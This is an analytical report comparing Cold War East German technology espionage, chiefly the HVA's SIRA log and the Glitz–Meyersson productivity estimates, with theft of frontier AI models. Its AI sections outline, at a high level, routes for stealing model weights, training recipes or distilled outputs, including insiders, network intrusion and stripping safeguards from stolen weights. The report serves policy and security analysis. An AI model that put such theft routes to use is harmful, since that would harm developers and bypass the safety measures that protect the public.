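# East German industrial espionage and the theft of frontier AI models: what the comparison shows

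## The two cases and the terms needed to compare them

Industrial espionage is the secret collection of other people's technology for economic use. Some authors use the term only for companies that spy on competitors and call spying by governments "economic espionage", but writing on East Germany generally uses "industrial espionage" for the state's spying too. From the 1960s until 1989 the HVA, the foreign intelligence branch of East Germany's Ministry for State Security (the Stasi), collected Western industrial technology on a large scale and logged what it received. The log survived the collapse of the state, and *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) compares it with productivity figures for East and West German industries. Economists have measured no other programme of state industrial espionage so closely.

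The East German case might show what a rival government or company would gain by stealing from an AI developer that keeps its technology secret. It is a record of actual espionage, whereas evidence on AI theft is much thinner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, reports no confirmed and publicly documented theft of a model's weights up to December 2025. But a 1980s computer factory and an AI developer hold different kinds of secrets, and a thief needs different things to profit from each.

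### East Germany behind the embargo

Before the Second World War, eastern and western Germany had similar incomes per head. In 1945 the victors divided the country into four occupation zones. Hünermund and Hipp (2025) recount in *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall* that the Soviet zone, in the east, started badly because most raw materials lay in the west and it lost production plant to dismantling and removal. The German Democratic Republic (GDR), founded there in 1949, wanted to be independent of the West. Central plans, rather than competition for customers, governed production in its "combines", which were large groups of state-owned factories. Growth was strong at first but then fell behind. The ruling Socialist Unity Party responded by training engineers and scientists, so by 1990 the GDR employed a larger share of its people in research and development than West Germany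 did. But these engineers and scientists had too little contact with the firms making the newest technology.

Technology ordinarily spreads openly, when firms buy foreign machines or license foreign designs, foreign companies build plants and bring their methods, and engineers travel and change employers. In the earlier working paper of the same title, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) judge that trade, foreign investment and migration were largely absent as channels between the two Germanies. Part of the reason was diplomatic. The historian Katja Hoyer describes in Engelsberg Ideas' *How East Germany lost the battle for technology* how, from 1955 to 1970, West Germany refused relations with any country that recognised the GDR, and few governments were willing to give up those relations. From 1961, the Berlin Wall stopped most movement of people.

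The Western embargo restricted exports to the Eastern Bloc. Western states coordinated it through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which dated from November 1949, met in Paris and was led by the United States. By 1984 its members were the United States, thirteen other NATO countries and Japan. The controls first covered arms. Over the decades the members extended them to "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian products advanced enough to have a possible military use, which included much computing and electronics.

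The controls tightened after Ronald Reagan became American president in 1981. He raised the matter with allied leaders at Ottawa that July. In January 1982 he followed up with a letter to the British prime minister, asking for tighter controls that were also "better enforced and administered" (*Reagan letter to Thatcher*). Nearly every other CoCom government received a similar letter. By 8 February, according to Hansard (1982), the record of the British Parliament, CoCom's members had held a high-level meeting and agreed unanimously on what to do.

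Two years later, CoCom allowed more types of computer to be sold to the East, as The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc* (1984) reported. It raised the ceiling on computing power by half and released most ordinary personal computers, including the Apple II. At the same time, it widened the ban on exporting the designs and blueprints for making computers. Until then, only the United States had tight legal controls on the export of such know-how. The allies were now allowing more sales of the product while restricting the means of producing it more tightly, which is roughly the position of a company that sells answers from its AI model but keeps the model to itself.

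The embargo always had gaps. West Germany accepted that militarily critical technology should stay in the West, but its governments also saw trade as a way to make the two blocs depend on each other. The National Academies' *The United States and the Federal Republic of Germany* traces this difference from Washington back almost to CoCom's beginnings. *Out of Sight* (Zatlin 2008), a study of one East German technology smuggler, notes that West German enforcement was never as thorough as the Americans wished. Japan sold the GDR whole production lines. Hoyer describes Toshiba's help with colour television factories and, in 1982, a plant able to make 750,000 cassette recorders. "Largely absent" is therefore somewhat too strong. East Germany could openly buy a cassette-recorder factory, though it could not buy the means to make advanced computers as freely.

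The GDR also had financial reasons to acquire technology covertly. By the late 1970s, Zatlin writes, the country's industrial equipment was old, the planning system could not renew it, and the technological lag behind the West was growing. The party leadership chose microelectronics as the remedy, but licences and imported plant had to be paid for in Western currency, and the GDR was already deep in debt to the West. The Soviet Union was little help because it guarded its own research. The leadership concluded that covert acquisition was the most effective route left. Export controls were a poor defence against it. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a review of American export policy, states that such controls restrict sales and were not designed to stop spies.

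In the East German case, "espionage" covers acquiring working hardware as well as stealing documents. The GDR bought embargoed machines through front companies and smuggled them home.

### What a thief could take from an AI developer

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, converts the user's text into numbers and combines them with billions of stored numbers, called model weights, to predict the next piece of text. It repeats this calculation until the answer is complete. During training, the developer runs enormous quantities of data through the model while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The American research organisation RAND, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), describes the weights as the parameters that "encode the core capabilities of an AI model".

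A closed developer is a company that sells use of its model but keeps the weights and its methods for producing them secret. Customers send questions to the company's computers and receive answers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars. It also finds that closed models are more capable on average than open-weight ones, which is why they are worth stealing.

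A thief who copies a model's weights, and has the code and enough suitable chips to run them, can use the model at once without understanding how the developer made it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls the weights the end-product of the developer's whole investment in computing, data and engineering. It adds that a thief could remove the safeguards, since many of them are in the weights. A smuggled computer also worked on arrival, but it was only one machine, whereas copied weights can run on as many machines as the thief can supply. The weights do not show how to make the next model, however. The thief can adapt the stolen model with further training, but the developer meanwhile moves on to newer ones.

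The training recipe is the know-how for making a model: the data, the architecture (the layout of the calculation), the algorithms and settings, the order of the training stages, and the lessons from failed runs. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) study something close to this, which they call "algorithmic insights". They stress that it is spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and the expertise of staff, rather than stored in a single file. An outsider can learn parts of it from a short conversation or a look at a screen. A rival who obtains the recipe must still train the model with its own chips and engineers, at its own expense. But the recipe also gives the rival a basis for building successors, which the weights alone would not.

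Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage calls it a shortcut that uses a model's outputs "rather than the weights themselves". A rival sends the closed model many questions, discards the bad answers, and trains its own model on the rest. The result is a different model, and its quality depends on the questions, the filtering and how good the rival's model was to begin with. The developer sells those answers, and Brundage doubts that it can do much about distillation without making its product less useful.

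Cut off from the technological frontier, East German engineers relied heavily on reverse engineering, which means taking a finished product apart to work out how its maker built it. Distillation also starts from the product. But successful reverse engineers come to understand the product at least well enough to build it, while a company that distils may end up with a fair imitation and little idea of how the original was made.

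### Know-how that does not fit in a file

Some of the knowledge in a factory or laboratory is written down as drawings, formulas, machine settings or code. Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Hünermund and Hipp describe it as the product of personal experience and practical skill, and note that firms acquire it by hiring the people who have it. The distinction is old in espionage. Glitz and Meyersson quote the historian Doron Ben-Atar on the American agents who roamed Britain around 1800, looking for both the new machines and "skilled workers who could run and maintain those machines".

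In AI, tacit knowledge matters most for the recipe. A document may give the settings of the run that worked but leave out the many that failed, or the early signs an experienced engineer would use to recognize that a run was going wrong. Running a finished set of weights also takes some skill, but it is much closer to ordinary server operation.

Even complete instructions help only a recipient who can follow them. Absorptive capacity is the skills, equipment and prior knowledge that a recipient needs to use outside knowledge. Suppose a small foundry gets a competitor's drawings and alloy specification for a pump housing. If it has a furnace that holds its temperature, a laboratory to test the metal and moulders who know why castings crack, it can probably make the part soon. A workshop that lacks these could produce scrap from the same documents.

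The capacity a thief needs depends on what is stolen. Using stolen weights mainly takes chips and people who can operate them. Using a stolen training recipe takes a large part of the capacity the developer has, and a rival who already has that much may need the recipe less. Distillation falls somewhere in between, because the rival must be able to train a model but can rely on the target for some of the hard discoveries. Much of the argument over East Germany is also about capacity, namely how far its factories could use what the spies delivered.

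### From target to advantage

Stokes (2000), in *Constructing Socialism*, a history of East German technology, breaks a Stasi technology mission into four steps: identifying the target, mobilising an agent, moving the item to the GDR, and handing it to the right people there. Any gain came after the hand-over, so a comparison with AI needs a chain of steps that continues past that point. In this report, the hand-over counts as part of the transfer.

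1. Choosing a target. Stasi officers in East Berlin picked a company or laboratory and, within it, a machine, a system or a body of information. A rival in AI picks a developer and also has to decide whether to go after weights, recipe or answers.
2. Gaining access. The Stasi's usual method was to win over an employee of the target or to place one there. An insider, meaning someone with legitimate access who takes or passes on secrets, can do the same at an AI developer. A hacker can try the network, against defences that RAND grades on a scale of five security levels. For distillation, access may be as simple as a customer account.
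3. Transferring the material. An agent carrying something small could cross from West Berlin past border guards with orders to let him through, while bulky or embargoed machines took roundabout routes, often arranged from Vienna. Weights and answers travel as data. Parts of a recipe can leave in the memory of someone who changes jobs, which, as Brundage remarks, people in the industry do all the time.
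4. Putting it to use. East German engineers had to copy the device or fit the process into their own production. The AI equivalents are running the weights, carrying out the recipe, or training on the collected answers.
5. Gaining an advantage. For East Germany this meant higher productivity, and a smaller gap to a West that kept improving. For an AI rival it could mean customers, military uses or a shorter distance to the leading developers.

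In both cases, the last step, the gain, is hard to measure because it is the difference between what the recipient achieved and what it would have achieved without the theft, and nobody observes the second quantity. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, warned against attributing Chinese progress in AI to theft alone. She named hacking, insiders and distillation as real threats, but pointed out that Chinese researchers are themselves inventive. East Germany also had its own engineers and research, so any estimate of what the spies contributed has to subtract what those people would have achieved anyway.

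The East German numbers cover two steps in the chain. The HVA's log records what arrived, which is the third step, and the industrial statistics measure how productive each sector was, which is the fifth. Historians have had to use archives and interviews to piece together what the factories did with the material in between.

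## How East Germany ordered, collected and distributed Western technology

The log that economists later used was an everyday tool in the HVA's offices. To interpret it, readers need to know who requested each item, who obtained it and who received it, because these people affected what the log includes and omits.

### The Sector for Science and Technology

The HVA started in 1951 with twelve employees. By 1989 it had 3,299 full-time staff, plus almost 1,500 people who worked for it under cover. These figures come from Stasi-Mediathek's *Dienstanweisung Nr. HV A 1/88*, an annotated online edition of the service's last directive on handling information. In 1971 Markus Wolf, who led the HVA from 1952 to 1986, created a separate division for technology espionage, the Sector for Science and Technology.

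Glitz and Meyersson report that the Sector had about 260 full-time staff at the end of 1988. Three departments collected material. Department XIII covered energy, biology and chemistry, Department XIV covered electronics and electrical engineering, and Department XV covered machine building and embargoed goods. Department V evaluated this material. The Sector also had a few smaller working groups.

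In a chapter of *The Stasi at Home and Abroad* (ed. Spiekermann, 2014), Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA, writes that most of the Sector's officers had degrees in science or engineering and that the Sector ran almost half of the HVA's agents. The second claim is based on the Rosenholz files, HVA records that the CIA obtained and later shared with German counterintelligence. If it is right, less than a tenth of the HVA's full-time staff handled nearly half of its agents.

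Glitz and Meyersson report that, besides computers, these agents sought ways to save energy and process raw materials more efficiently, uses for by-products, new synthetic materials, and biological methods for growing crops and raising animals. Much of this would have made an ordinary factory cheaper to run without bringing it close to the technological frontier. The Sector's intelligence also went to the Soviet Union. Fischer considers scientific and technical intelligence even more important to the Soviet Union than to the GDR, and some of the Sector's work may have done little for East German industry.

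### From request to delivery

Orders often began with state enterprises, which sent wish lists to the HVA. The HVA gave each request a number. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann of Carl Zeiss Jena, the East German optics company, applied for documents and samples of a new memory chip. His application became number 51,87,00086, in which 51 stood for the company, 87 for the year he was to get the material, and 86 for the application. The HVA could then match deliveries to orders, and the log lists several items that helped to "partly realize" Biermann's. Robotron, the state computer maker, asked for information on the same chip and also received material.

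Sometimes an officer learned that a source could get a certain machine or report before anyone in East Germany had asked for it. The officer then needed to find out whether anyone wanted it. Under the directive in Stasi-Mediathek, such offers went to Department V. If the collecting officers asked, it gave them a written opinion or drew up a task for the source. Department V therefore influenced what the spies tried to get, as well as evaluating what they collected.

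Expensive items needed further approval. A regional Stasi office that wanted more money than its operational budget allowed had to describe how it would obtain the item, how secure the operation was and why it needed that sum. If the seller wanted payment in advance, the office had to explain why the risk was worth taking and what guarantees it had. The request then went to the head of the Sector. These were the rules at the very end of the GDR, and practice in the 1970s may have been looser.

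The item might be a document that an employee had taken from a Western company, or it might be hardware. Zatlin describes a hardware delivery in March 1985. Gerhardt Ronneberger, an electrical engineer whom the Stasi had recruited in 1965, met a West German businessman in Gera, a town near the Bavarian border. The businessman had smuggled in 3,000 semiconductors and a computer monitor, for which he received 60,000 West German marks. On the way back to East Berlin, Ronneberger's car broke down with the goods in the boot. After more than an hour, the driver of a BMW with diplomatic plates offered him a tow. Ronneberger feared that the driver was a Western agent, but accepted because he saw no alternative. A few days later he had to account for the missing hours to his case officer.

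When an item reached the HVA, the unit that had obtained it filled in a standard form with the date, the type of item (an informant's report, a document or a working sample), a short title and the intended recipients. The unit also recorded the source's code name, registration number and reliability. Specialist evaluators then created an entry in SIRA with keywords describing the content. The HVA passed the material to enterprises or research institutes that might use it, and they assessed it again from their own point of view.

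The HVA graded much of what it received, with I for "very valuable" and II for "valuable". James Hall, an American sergeant at a listening post in West Berlin, sold military secrets. According to Fischer, the HVA attributed 232 reports to him and graded 169 of them I and 59 II. Hall was an exceptional source, so his grades don't show how the HVA rated ordinary technical material such as a chemical formula. Working samples often received no grade. Department V registered a machine separately and left it ungraded if it was not under embargo and the HVA had bought it for industry to compare or copy.

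The code name let an evaluator judge a delivery without knowing who had sent it, but the contents could still help identify the source. If only four people at a Western company had a certain drawing, a leak from an East German factory could put all four under suspicion. Showing a factory more of such a document made the document more useful to the factory but increased the risk to the source.

East German engineers also had trouble getting their questions answered. Someone at Robotron who did not understand a Siemens drawing could hardly ask Siemens. He could file another request and hope that a source had access to the answer, which would have to come back through the case officer and Department V. When equipment was smuggled in, the East Germans sometimes had closer contact with the seller, although he did not necessarily know how to run the production line. On the same visit in 1985, Ronneberger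 took the businessman around a ceramics combine in Hermsdorf, where he saw some of the equipment he had sold and heard what the plant would need next.

Zatlin sees a wider problem in the separation between agents, who were supposed to report what they saw, and senior officers, who decided what it meant. In his example, the West German authorities arrested one of the GDR's main suppliers of computer components, and Ronneberger found a replacement who delivered complicated embargoed goods quickly and without trouble. Ronneberger's case officer took the lack of trouble as a sign that a Western intelligence service was behind the deliveries. A hostile service might well have set such a trap, but the suspicion meant that even a successful delivery could count against the man who had arranged it.

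### The Stasi office at Carl Zeiss Jena

The Stasi set up a branch office at Carl Zeiss Jena that supplied the company directly with information and material, while most enterprises could only submit wish lists.

Zeiss and the Stasi already had close ties. Ronneberger, whom the Stasi had recruited in 1965, was Zeiss's head of foreign trade from 1973 to 1978. A Stasi office on the company's premises presumably also made it easier to ask the spies new questions, although the answers still depended on what a source in the West could reach.

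According to research that Glitz and Meyersson cite, the Stasi gave Zeiss material worth more than 8 million West German marks between 1977 and 1989. That is about 600,000 marks a year, or roughly ten deliveries the size of Ronneberger's. The sum is hard to interpret. If it reflects what the Stasi paid, it could be far less than Zeiss would have spent developing the same things itself, or far more than the company gained from them if its engineers could not use everything.

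An earlier study compared Zeiss in Jena with its West German counterpart, Carl Zeiss Oberkochen, and credited the Jena company with "remarkable competence" in innovation for a firm in a socialist economy. Glitz and Meyersson point out that the Stasi supplied a significant part of what went into that innovation. The competence may still have been real, since a company needs good engineers to use stolen optics. But anyone who looked only at the products would have credited the innovation entirely to the engineers in Jena.

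### The informants

Before 1961, the HVA could send agents west among the many East Germans who were emigrating. The Berlin Wall made this much harder, so it turned to recruiting people who already lived in West Germany, especially at universities. A student was of little use at first but might later get a job in a laboratory or company that the HVA wanted to infiltrate.

Most of the technology informants were male salaried employees, usually engineers or people with science degrees, and they tended to be in the middle ranks. Some worked in personnel departments and others were businessmen. Peter Alwardt, code name "Alfred", was an engineer at the electrical company AEG/Telefunken, and Peter Köhler, code name "Schulze", worked for the American chip maker Texas Instruments. Dieter Feuerstein, an engineer at the aerospace company MBB, passed on top-secret military plans. Not all of the informants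 were German. Elo's *DDR:n tieteellis-tekninen vakoilu kylmän sodan aikana* examines a Finnish researcher who was a source in the 1980s under the name "Larsen".

Middle rank was probably an advantage, because an engineer who works with drawings every day needs no excuse to have them, while a director might have to ask for them.

Most Stasi informants, in East and West together, acted out of conviction, according to Stasi-Mediathek. Fewer did it for money, and blackmail was rarer still. Informants typically stayed for six to ten years or longer. The service distrusted volunteers because they might only want money or might be working for the other side. Even so, about 5 per cent of the HVA's West German informants at the end had volunteered.

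The HVA could not simply move its sources to wherever East German planners had a new need, because what a source could deliver depended on his job. A chemist at a dye works had the wrong training for a chip laboratory, and even with the right training he would have had to get a job there and work his way up to the interesting documents. Recruiting someone new would often have been easier, but that also took years. The flow of secrets from an industry in any one year therefore depended partly on people the HVA had recruited long before.

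Few informants seem to have been caught while the GDR existed. Fischer describes one of West Germany's rare successes, in which its counterintelligence service analyzed residents' registration records by computer to find agents living under false identities. It caught several dozen, and Wolf had to recall many others. By comparison, about 6,000 West Germans and West Berliners worked for the HVA over its four decades, according to an extrapolation in Stasi-Mediathek. Many of the informants in the technology log stopped delivering, but Glitz and Meyersson could not establish why. The informants may have been afraid, changed jobs or had nothing left to deliver.

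### Copying the IBM 360

The best-known copy was of IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964 that could share programs. Copying it made sense because a machine that executed the same instructions could run software written for IBM customers, so its maker did not have to write all the software itself.

According to Inventing Europe, an online history of technology, most Western computers in East Germany in the early 1960s came from the American company Control Data Corporation. Its salesmen offered models that the embargo allowed, at lower prices, while IBM refused to negotiate. By the end of the decade, the Soviet Union wanted American technology and standards throughout the Eastern Bloc. IBM's designs became the model to follow, and East Germany copied them.

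By 1970 East German specialists had acquired and reverse engineered more than a dozen computers, including the IBM 360. With a machine to study, they didn't have to guess what a good computer should look like, but they still had to build one that behaved the same way from components that Eastern factories could supply. The government had founded the Robotron combine in April 1969 and concentrated its developers in Dresden and Karl-Marx-Stadt.

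By 1973, nine years after IBM had presented the original, Robotron's Dresden works was producing only 80 to 100 computers a year, a figure that Glitz and Meyersson take from the historian Kristie Macrakis. But the computers were in regular production, and Robotron went on to build others that were compatible with IBM's. Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *ESER 1055* describes a later one, part of a series that the Eastern Bloc countries developed together. Programming and operating it was basically the same as on an IBM machine. The museum's example ran until 1994, after the GDR had ceased to exist.

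The successful copy therefore required an actual machine, a state enterprise with its own developers, and several years. The HVA's log has hardly any entries from before 1970, so it helps little in tracing how the specialists got the machine.

### What SIRA contains and what it leaves out

SIRA's survival was unlikely. The Stasi began destroying its files in the autumn of 1989, and citizens who occupied its offices from December gradually stopped the destruction, except at the HVA. *The reconstruction of torn documents*, published by the BStU, the agency that kept the Stasi's records, explains that political bodies approved the destruction of more files, including the HVA's, in the first half of 1990. According to the DDR Museum's *From scraps of paper to mountains of files*, almost all of the HVA's files were gone by the end of that spring.

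The computer data survived through what Glitz and Meyersson call "a stroke of luck", and investigators later decoded it. Staunton reported in *GDR records may expose spies* that dozens of Westerners could be exposed, so many had evidently remained undiscovered after the GDR ended.

The part of SIRA that covers science and technology contains 189,725 items, received between 1968 and 1989. The records for 1968, 1969 and 1989 are incomplete. From 1970 to 1988, the HVA logged an average of about 9,560 items a year. The annual total fell from 12,145 in 1971 to 6,740 in 1979, then rose to a peak of 15,658 in 1988.

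Fischer gives a much lower figure for the Sector in the mid-1980s, about 3,400 reports and samples a year, compared with around 10,500 in SIRA. He may be counting something narrower, since SIRA also includes technical material from informants whom other parts of the HVA ran, and one delivery could perhaps produce several entries. SIRA is better evidence of the volume of material because it is the service's own running record, while Fischer's figure is an estimate.

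The items came from 2,968 informants. The median informant delivered 4 items over a whole career, while the mean was 52 because a few informants delivered far more than the rest. (Dividing all items by all informants gives 64, so the published mean presumably leaves out some entries.) Glitz and Meyersson attribute the low median to the difficulty of reaching useful material and to the Stasi's caution with its sources. The HVA rated about two thirds of the informants "reliable", its highest grade, and had not checked about 4 per cent.

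The most productive source, "Froebel", delivered 5,344 items between 1982 and 1989. He worked at the East German embassy in Washington, where he could have collected a good deal of technical literature without stealing anything. SIRA counts each item once, whether it is a conference paper or the plans for a production line, so the source with the most items was not necessarily the most valuable.

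Glitz and Meyersson used the evaluators' keywords to find out which industries the material concerned. The evaluators had entered 143,005 different keywords, more than two thirds of them only once. "IBM" was the 29th most common. Glitz and Meyersson took the 2,000 most common and matched those they could to sixteen industries, which placed 151,627 items in at least one industry. Computers, electronics and office machines accounted for 100,279 items, chemicals for 33,409, energy and water supply for 23,485, and machine building for 23,152. An item could count in several industries, so a report on controlling a chemical plant by computer might appear under both chemicals and computers.

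About 38,000 items did not fit any of the sixteen industries. Some had keywords too general to classify, and others concerned fields such as agriculture, medicine or aerospace.

SIRA entries give the source, date and description of each document but not the document itself, so researchers cannot read it to judge its quality. Other branches of the Stasi also collected Western secrets, and Stasi-Mediathek describes them as almost equal to the HVA in this work. Their deliveries did not have to go through SIRA, and neither did everything that trading companies bought or smuggled for their own industries. An industry that relied mostly on such purchases would therefore appear in SIRA to have received less help than it did.

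## How much the espionage raised productivity, industry by industry

Glitz and Meyersson's main estimate, published in 2020, is that without espionage East German industry would have ended the Cold War 13.3 per cent less productive relative to West German industry. Based on the productivity gap reported in an earlier draft of their article, East German industry in 1989 got about 35 units of output from the labour and capital that gave West German industry 100. Without espionage it would have got about 30, so the spying made a real difference but left most of the gap.

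The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020), a summary of the article, reproduces a chart of East German production of microcomputers and personal computers alongside the number of HVA items with keywords such as "Intel" and "Zilog", two makers of microprocessors. A second panel covers polyester fibre and polyester silk. In both panels, output and intelligence moved closely together. This correlation alone proves little about whether the espionage raised output, because a factory preparing to make computers would also have sent the HVA more requests about Intel chips. The study had to separate the effect of the deliveries from the effect of the plans that prompted them.

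### Comparable figures for two different economies

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. An industry's TFP growth is the growth of its output per worker minus α times the growth of its capital per worker, where α is capital's share of income. If output per worker rises by 9 per cent, capital per worker rises by 12 per cent, and α is a third, TFP grows by 5 per cent.

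East Germany used the Eastern Bloc's accounting system and set prices by plan, so its official statistics are not directly comparable with West Germany's. Gerhard Heske reconstructed output, employment and investment for sixteen industries from original records and unpublished papers of the East German Statistical Office. He could convert the values into euros because many East German products also had prices in West German marks after the monetary union of July 1990. There were no figures for the capital stock, so Glitz and Meyersson started from an estimate for 1950, added each year's investment and wrote off 6 per cent of the total every year.

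The ruling party treated statistics as propaganda, which is a reason to doubt the data. Glitz and Meyersson reply that the manipulation tended to happen when figures were published, while Heske worked from confidential internal figures. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't solve the problem of prices.

The study compares the two countries using the log TFP gap, the natural logarithm of West German TFP divided by East German TFP. A gap of zero means the two are equally productive, and a gap of 1 means West Germany is about 2.7 times as productive. These levels are uncertain. In the 2017 draft, which set α at about a third everywhere, the gap in electronics was 1.64 in 1989, making West Germany about five times as productive. For the published article, Glitz and Meyersson used a separate α for each industry and country, taking East Germany's from the ten countries that joined the European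 Union in 2004. With these values, the average gap in electronics is 2.12, or about eight times. The same figures show East German energy and water supply as much more productive than West German, which is hard to believe and may result from the price conversion.

The estimates are based on changes in the gap, so an error in the figures biases them only if it changes over time. For example, if an industry's managers inflated their figures more and more in the same years that the HVA was delivering more, the estimates would include growth that never happened as an effect of espionage.

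### The equation and the main estimate

Glitz and Meyersson relate the change in an industry's gap over three years to the number of items that the HVA received on that industry in the three years before. In simplified notation, the equation is:

G(j, t+3) − G(j, t) = ρ · S(j, t)/Y(j, t) + η · P(j, t) − θ · G(j, t) + λ(j) + π(t) + ε(j, t)

- G(j, t) is the log TFP gap in industry j and year t. The left side is negative when East Germany catches up.
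- S(j, t) is the number of items on the industry in the three years up to t, and Y(j, t) is the industry's East German output in millions of euros at 1995 prices. ρ is the effect of espionage, and is negative if espionage helps.
- P(j, t) is West German patent applications per million euros of output minus the East German figure. It stands in for each country's own research, since no consistent figures for research spending exist.
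- θ allows an industry that is further behind to catch up faster by ordinary means.
- λ(j) is a constant for each industry that absorbs its usual rate of catching up or falling behind. π(t) does the same for anything that affected all industries in the same period.
- ε(j, t) is everything else.

The equation divides S by Y because it comes from a simple model in which an industry's TFP depends on a stock of knowledge from espionage. TFP growth then equals the extra output from one more unit of that knowledge, multiplied by the new knowledge per unit of output. ρ is therefore a rate of return, with its sign reversed because the equation measures a gap. The model assumes that old secrets do not lose their value and that each item adds the same amount of knowledge, which is plainly untrue of the items in SIRA.

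The published estimate of ρ is −0.052, so one more item per million euros of output over three years went with a gap about 5 per cent narrower three years later. Such estimates are often multiplied by the standard deviation of the flow, here 1.40 items per million euros. This gives a narrowing of 0.073, or 7.3 percentage points in the article's terms.

Stating the effect per standard deviation makes it look larger than what a typical industry experienced. The standard deviation mostly reflects permanent differences between industries, such as the 5.3 items per million euros in electronics against 0.2 in food, and the industry fixed effects, λ(j), remove those differences. Within electronics, the flow had a standard deviation of 0.61, which corresponds to a change of about 3 per cent in the productivity gap. The flow varied most in rubber and plastics, where the corresponding change was about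 5 per cent, and hardly at all in food.

The study has 240 observations, but they come from only sixteen industries and from overlapping periods. With so few independent groups, the usual methods can understate statistical uncertainty. Glitz and Meyersson therefore also used a wild cluster bootstrap. It randomly flips the signs of whole industries' errors to create many artificial data sets in which espionage has no effect. About 1 per cent of these data sets gave a result as strong as the real one. With the 80 observations from periods that do not overlap, the estimate was almost the same, at −0.053, but the share rose to 5 per cent. Estimates ranged from −0.042 to −0.054 under twenty combinations of assumptions about α and how fast machinery wears out.

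The choice of the divisor, Y, matters more. If an industry has one bad year, its output falls, so the number of items per unit of output jumps. The productivity gap widens and then narrows as production recovers, and the recovery looks like a benefit of espionage. To guard against this, Glitz and Meyersson also divided by output in 1970, or by output three years earlier, and still found the effect. But when they used items per worker, the number of items or its logarithm, they found no effect distinguishable from zero. The result therefore depends on measuring espionage relative to output. There is a theoretical reason to do so, but a reader who doubts the theory has grounds to doubt the estimate.

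The choice of a three-year interval also strengthens the result. The estimate is −0.032 over one year and −0.034 over five. If espionage had no effect, the chance of an estimate at least this far from zero is 11 per cent for one year and 30 per cent for five, according to the bootstrap. One year was probably too short for a factory to use what it got. Longer intervals leave fewer observations and give other events more time to obscure the effect.

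### Whether espionage caused the narrowing

If West German companies in some industry had a few very inventive years, the productivity gap would widen and informants would find more to take. The estimate would then understate the benefit of espionage. The HVA might also have concentrated on industries that East German planners were about to favour with new plant or better engineers. In that case, the estimate would attribute to espionage progress that would have happened anyway.

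To deal with this, Glitz and Meyersson used two instrumental variables, which are things that change the amount of espionage but have no other connection to productivity. Any change in productivity that follows from them must therefore be due to the espionage. Both variables rely on the difficulty the HVA had in moving informants from one industry to another.

The first method uses informants who were already active in 1970. It holds constant each informant's share of that year's deliveries and how those deliveries were divided among industries. Suppose an engineer supplied 2 per cent of the items in 1970, three quarters of them on chemicals. The calculation then assigns chemicals 1.5 per cent of everything the 1970 group delivered in later years, whatever he went on to send. The resulting estimates predict the real flow well. The method is valid if the HVA's placements in 1970 had nothing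 to do with later changes in how fast particular industries caught up. That is believable for the early 1970s, since recruiting and placing an informant took years. It is less certain if the HVA had already filled an industry with informants because the leadership had long-term plans for it.

The second uses informants who stopped reporting. For each industry, Glitz and Meyersson calculated how many items recently departed informants would have supplied had they continued at their usual rate. They counted only informants who had supplied at least about 20 items a year, because the HVA was unlikely to drop such productive people by choice. This assumes that informants left for reasons such as retirement or a lost job. The assumption would fail if West German counterintelligence had cracked down in the industries that were about to advance fastest, because the loss of informants would then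 coincide with a productivity gap that was widening for another reason. Glitz and Meyersson found no evidence of such targeting, and West Germany caught few of these informants.

In the published appendix, Glitz and Meyersson report an effect of −0.072 with the first instrument and −0.120 with the second. Both are larger in magnitude than the main estimate of −0.052, so neither suggests that the main estimate overstates the effect. They are also much less certain: according to the bootstrap, a result as strong as either would occur about 15 per cent of the time if there were no real effect. The second instrument is also sensitive to the interval length. Its estimate has the opposite sign with one-year intervals, and it is useless with five-year intervals because departures then no longer predict the flow of items.

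East Germany did not share its secrets with countries such as Austria or Japan, so the HVA's deliveries should not predict whether those countries caught up with West Germany. In the draft, Glitz and Meyersson ran this placebo test on eighteen countries, using output per worker because comparable TFP figures were not available. The estimate for East Germany on this measure was −0.038. The estimates for seventeen of the eighteen countries were statistically indistinguishable from zero, while Luxembourg's was weakly significant and had the opposite sign. The estimate for all the countries together was −0.015.

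The placebo test makes it unlikely that the HVA's deliveries simply followed West German innovation, but it does not rule this out. The estimates for the United States, Portugal and Japan were all slightly larger than East Germany's, but too imprecise to be statistically significant. The margin of error around the combined estimate runs from about −0.06 to +0.03, which includes the East German result.

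The gap could also have narrowed because West Germany slowed down. In the draft, more deliveries were associated with faster TFP growth in East Germany (0.027 per item per million euros), but the association in West Germany was indistinguishable from zero (−0.006). This would be expected if East and West German companies rarely competed for the same customers. The results for output per worker in the published appendix of Glitz and Meyersson are similar, except that in one looser version of the equation, West German growth was slightly lower where the HVA collected more (−0.014), and this result remains statistically significant under the bootstrap. A small part of the narrowing may therefore have come from slower growth in West Germany. The East German case provides little evidence about how much theft harms the victim when thief and victim sell to the same customers, as two AI companies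 often would.

The appendix also reports a result for exports, which does not depend on the reconstructed TFP figures. Across 86 products, East German exports grew somewhat faster where the HVA had delivered more information. This relationship is too uncertain to add much evidence, and it disappears with the second instrument.

### Why other figures are in circulation

The figure of 13.3 per cent replaced several earlier ones. In the draft of June 2017, Glitz and Meyersson put the log productivity gap in 1989 at 1.06, which means West German industry was 189 per cent more productive than East German industry. Without espionage, the log gap would have been 0.061 larger, or about 1.12, and the West German lead would have been 207 per cent.

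The ratio grows by 6.3 per cent, from 2.89 to 3.07, so the lead grows by 18 percentage points. The draft's abstract wrongly gives this change as "6.3 percentage points". The New Zealand Initiative's *The economics of cheating* reported a gap "6.3 percent larger", which is correct only if "gap" means the ratio.

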